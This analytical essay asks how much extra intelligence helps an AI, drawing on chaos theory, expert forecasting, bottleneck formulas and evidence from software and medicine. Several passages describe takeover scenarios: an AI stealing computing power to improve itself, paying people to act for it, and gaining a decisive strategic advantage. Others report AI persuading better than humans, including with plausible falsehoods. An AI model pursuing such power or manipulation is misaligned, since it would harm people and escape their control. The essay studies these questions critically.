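When the essay appeared, computers were further ahead of people at simple, well-defined tasks than at complex, open-ended ones. The essay suggested that AI might have been immature, or that complex tasks might become so much harder at higher levels that people were already near the limit. AI has since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so in mathematics at least, its earlier weakness didn't mean that people were near the limit.

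### Why some things can't be predicted

Choosing well usually requires predicting what each choice will lead to. Heninger and Johnson use chaos theory to show that some predictions are impossible, because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. The weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere are quite accurate for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

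Heninger (2023) works through the game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. If it starts at the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

$$10^{-10}\ \text{m}\times 5^{12}\approx 0.024\ \text{m}$$

which is about the size of a disk, so the ball could be almost anywhere. A player who knew the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict only three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine.

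People may be partly unpredictable for the same reason. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If this affects what people do, even a superintelligence might struggle to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. They say nobody yet knows how much chaos in the brain affects behaviour.

But a system can often succeed without predicting every detail. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. People can also correct their course. A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the more control you have over an outcome, the less far ahead you need to forecast it. Real pinball machines have flippers to give the player this kind of control. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says that a good planner would choose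 plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an ASI could do, but argues that an ASI could still outsmart humanity. This seems right as far as chaos is concerned, because people face the same uncertainty, and a system competing with them would only need to predict better than they do.

### Expertise needs feedback

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Sotala asks how close people are to the limits of prediction. He starts from research on human experts, including a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly even with long experience.

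Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, while an intelligence analyst gets a new kind of problem each time and may never learn the answer. Reinforcement learning would be hard to apply to the analyst's job for the same reasons.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that people are close to them. An early preprint of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites superforecasters, the most accurate volunteers in a large forecasting project led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They had no special knowledge of most of the topics, yet they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead.

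The preprint suggests that AI could predict events better than people by considering more causes at once. People can usually keep track of about three causes when they imagine how events will unfold, whereas computer models can include thousands. A field can also become more predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and anyone judging by the forecasters of that time would have greatly underestimated how accurate forecasts could become.

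Even a small advantage can matter if there are many chances to use it. A card player with a 52 per cent chance of winning each hand, at equal stakes, is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000 hands, even though a single hand is close to a coin toss. A trading firm makes thousands of bets, so it could get rich from such an advantage. But a general who fights one decisive battle could easily lose despite having the better plan.

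### Limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list limits that would apply to any intelligence. In physics, no signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. In mathematics, no single program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Some problems may also need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, although approximate methods often work well in practice.

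An ASI would probably run into more ordinary limits first. It would have to wait for experiments on living things, economies or societies unless it could simulate them accurately enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials. Instruments have limited precision, and reasoning cannot recover information that nobody collected.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the list doesn't show whether an ASI could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate. Known physics doesn't rule out a cure for ageing, but we can't infer from that how many experiments finding one would take.

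### The case for large returns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "cognitive superpowers" that an advanced AI might have: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A system with one of them could use it to get others. For instance, a system with superhuman hacking ability could steal computing power and use it to improve itself.

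Bostrom thought that one AI might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains that this part of his argument depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in hours or days, nobody would have time to respond. If that took years, rivals could build similar systems and governments could step in, though the AI might still become very powerful.

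Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence even if nobody can say how. A beginner who plays Stockfish can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed from seeing a ship what Spanish guns would do. An AI wouldn't need a body at first, because it could pay or persuade people to do physical work.

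Their argument is strongest in the areas people understand least, such as biology and the human mind, because there may be many effective moves that nobody has thought of. But Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent. An AI would start with people in control of the factories, power stations and computers it needed, which is more like playing without a queen. The outcome would depend on whether its greater ability could make up for that disadvantage.

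In his book, Bostrom imagines an AI that designs tiny molecular factories and uses them to take over the world. Lee replies that inventing such factories would take years of trial and error, expensive machinery and a lot of human help, and that people wouldn't help unless they understood what they were doing and why. When Lee raised the problem of trial and error with him in 2023, Bostrom said that a more intelligent designer could find a structure "more robust to uncertainty", much as Lego bricks click together without careful measurement.

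Engineers already do something similar when they make a bridge much stronger than their calculations require. But they know how much extra strength to add because they have centuries of experience with bridges. The first designer of a molecular factory would have no such experience and would need experiments to find out which designs were robust.

Second Thoughts gives a reason to expect large returns in complicated projects. Suppose that a poor planner uses twice as many steps as necessary, and that a poor worker takes twice as long over each step. The project then takes four times as long. If a large organisation doubled the work at each of five levels of planning, the project would take

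$$2^5 = 32$$

times as long as it needed to. An AI that planned well at every level could therefore achieve far more than its advantage at any one level would suggest.

### The case for small returns

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have to test a new system, train staff and decide who is responsible when it fails.

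They also distinguish capability from power. They think people gained control over their surroundings mostly through technology rather than by becoming more intelligent, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people with AI tools of their own. Society could also limit what a capable system is allowed to do, just as a company limits which contracts even a brilliant new employee can sign.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) answers with the history of chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted teams of one person and one computer, arguing for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. The essay says this advantage ended around 2013, when the human partner stopped adding anything. If the same happens in other fields, people with AI tools will keep up with an AI only by doing whatever their tools recommend.

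The essay also questions whether people can tell when they are near a limit. It reports that human efforts to predict protein shapes levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

In a 2022 essay about AI and long-term strategy, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman predicted that AI would have its largest advantages in tasks with clear goals and quick feedback, such as writing a program or designing a molecule. Extra intelligence helps less with plans that run for years, they argued, because those plans depend on too many unpredictable events. Human leaders could use AI for the short tasks and set the long-term strategy themselves, so an AI with long-term plans of its own might not be far ahead of them.

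As evidence, they point out that the people who run countries and companies are not usually the most intelligent. A Swedish study by Renée Adams and colleagues supports this. It used cognitive tests that men took for military service and found that the median head of a large company scored in the top 17 per cent, which means that about one man in six did at least as well.

These results cover only the human range, so they may be weak evidence about a system far outside it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that powerful people can't raise their own intelligence much, so they hire intelligent people instead. A president who employs thousands of scientists, for example, clearly values intelligence.

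According to AI Impacts, the disagreement depends on how close people are to the highest possible level in important skills. If they are close in most of them, perhaps with help from narrow AI, they would be at little disadvantage against a superintelligence, but being far below in many would be a serious disadvantage. People could also be close in long-term politics but far below in biology or hacking, and one large gap might be enough to put them at a serious disadvantage.

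### Amodei's marginal returns

Amodei takes a position between these in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes asking how much a little more intelligence improves a result when other resources stay the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask the same question about labour and machinery. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

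Amodei lists five things that intelligence may have to wait for or work around:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- systems that are chaotic or too complex to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He thinks these would limit a very intelligent system severely at first but less over time, since it could find ways around some of them. For example, a better laboratory method might replace a slow animal experiment. The system could never get around the laws of physics. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

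This would be about ten times the normal pace, which is very fast by historical standards but far slower than a transformation in days. The figure is Amodei's judgement, not a calculation, and he runs a company that sells AI. His framework is more useful than the number because we can use it to ask what is holding back each field.

### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by naming two areas in which they expected little superhuman advantage. They predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

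They reasoned that much of the error in these areas is unavoidable and that skilled people are already close to the minimum. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how this could work. In one version, the score for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.5. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

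$$2p(1-p)+2(q-p)^2$$

The first part is unavoidable. If p is 80 per cent, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.32, and someone who says 70 per cent expects 0.34. A superintelligence with the same information as a good human forecaster would therefore have little to gain. But the "true" probability depends on the information available, so a system that noticed evidence everyone else had missed might correctly raise its forecast to 95 per cent, for which the unavoidable part is less than 0.1.

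*AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already proving both predictions wrong. On forecasting, it cites a finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind superforecasters. If progress continued linearly, models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. These figures don't contradict the prediction, because models could match trained people without meaningfully outperforming them.

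The Metaculus Cup is a harder test of the prediction. Entrants give probabilities for several dozen questions about coming events, such as whether a country will have a military coup, and can update them as news arrives. Their scores depend on how their forecasts compare with other people's. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in a 60-question contest. An AI system has since won a Metaculus Cup.

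That win shows that AI can beat experienced individual forecasters, but it doesn't fully meet Narayanan and Kapoor's terms. The cup's questions aren't all geopolitical, and the AI beat individuals rather than a trained team with its own tools. Luck also strongly affects who comes first over a few dozen questions. A fair test would need hundreds of geopolitical questions and a team of superforecasters as the opponent.

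The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

It is less clear whether the donors acted against their own self-interest. They did in a narrow financial sense, since they lost money and got nothing material in return, but many people want to help a good cause and are glad that someone asked. A clearer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be for an AI to try to get people to do something they would regret, though some versions of that experiment would be unethical. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions cases in which people harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These cases fit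 the prediction's wording more closely, but they include no comparison with a trained human.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results count heavily against the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, even if they don't refute the exact prediction. Broad knowledge may partly explain these results. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes research in which the density of information in a message explained 44 per cent of AI's persuasive effect, while tailoring messages to individuals helped little. Messages with more plausible claims persuaded more people even when the claims were less accurate. A model can produce relevant facts, or convincing falsehoods, about almost any subject faster than a debate champion can.

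Before these persuasion results came out, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a guide to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say the core of their view is how AI and society affect each other, not any particular impact. A failed prediction about persuasion would therefore leave their account of slow adoption intact, but it would weaken their case that people with tools can keep up with AI, which relies partly on skilled people already being close to the limit.

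A persuasive system also needs people to engage with it, and other people and organisations compete for their attention. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* suggests that democracy may suffer less from AI's persuasive ability than from how institutions use AI.

### How bottlenecks absorb ability

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the total gain. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

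$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of a job 100 times as fast. Then the whole job runs

$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.009}\approx 9.2$$

times as fast. The table gives the result for other values:

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

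A system that does 99 per cent of a job at ten times human speed is as useful as one that does 90 per cent at a hundred times human speed. Once a system is fast, learning to do the remaining tasks can therefore be worth more than doing the others even faster. This advantage comes from breadth and doesn't depend on making discoveries. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

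Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with intelligence. Second Thoughts gives the example of a crane operator, who needs considerable skill but can't lift anything faster than the crane can. Similarly, a customer support agent can't finish a conversation before the customer does.

The formula also assumes that people keep organising the work the same way. If experiments become the slowest part of a project, researchers may run more of them at once or find ways to skip some. A company might redesign a product so it needs fewer approvals. Such changes reduce the share of the work that AI can't speed up, but they often take years.

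### Evidence from software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is unusually capable there and developers' work leaves detailed records. He and colleagues found that developers using AI made 2.09 times as many pull requests as the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that other developers can review before accepting it. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a doubling of this size would mean that it had taken over about

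$$1-\frac{1}{2.09}\approx 52\%$$

of the work that goes into a pull request. The true share would be larger if AI's part still took some time. But developers may also have split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the count without producing any more software.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work further towards the user. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, they found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, or to 2.8 times its previous level. Releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30 per cent. If we treat both figures as changes in speed, we can use the formula to find the share of the work that coding would have to be:

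$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/2.8}=1.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 36\%$$

On this reading, almost two-thirds of the work of producing a release is in tasks that AI didn't speed up, which would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to agree. This is only an illustration, because 180 per cent is the top of the range and extra code doesn't always bring a release closer.

Downloads didn't rise in line with releases. Users have limited time to try new software, and some of the new programs may do nothing they need. A better model could make the software more useful, but it wouldn't give users more time to try it.

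Medicine offers a longer record of how AI can be capable without transforming a profession. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon be better at reading scans. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and that it had hired 55 per cent more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so reading scans faster doesn't remove the need for radiologists. Cheaper and quicker scans may even lead doctors to order more.
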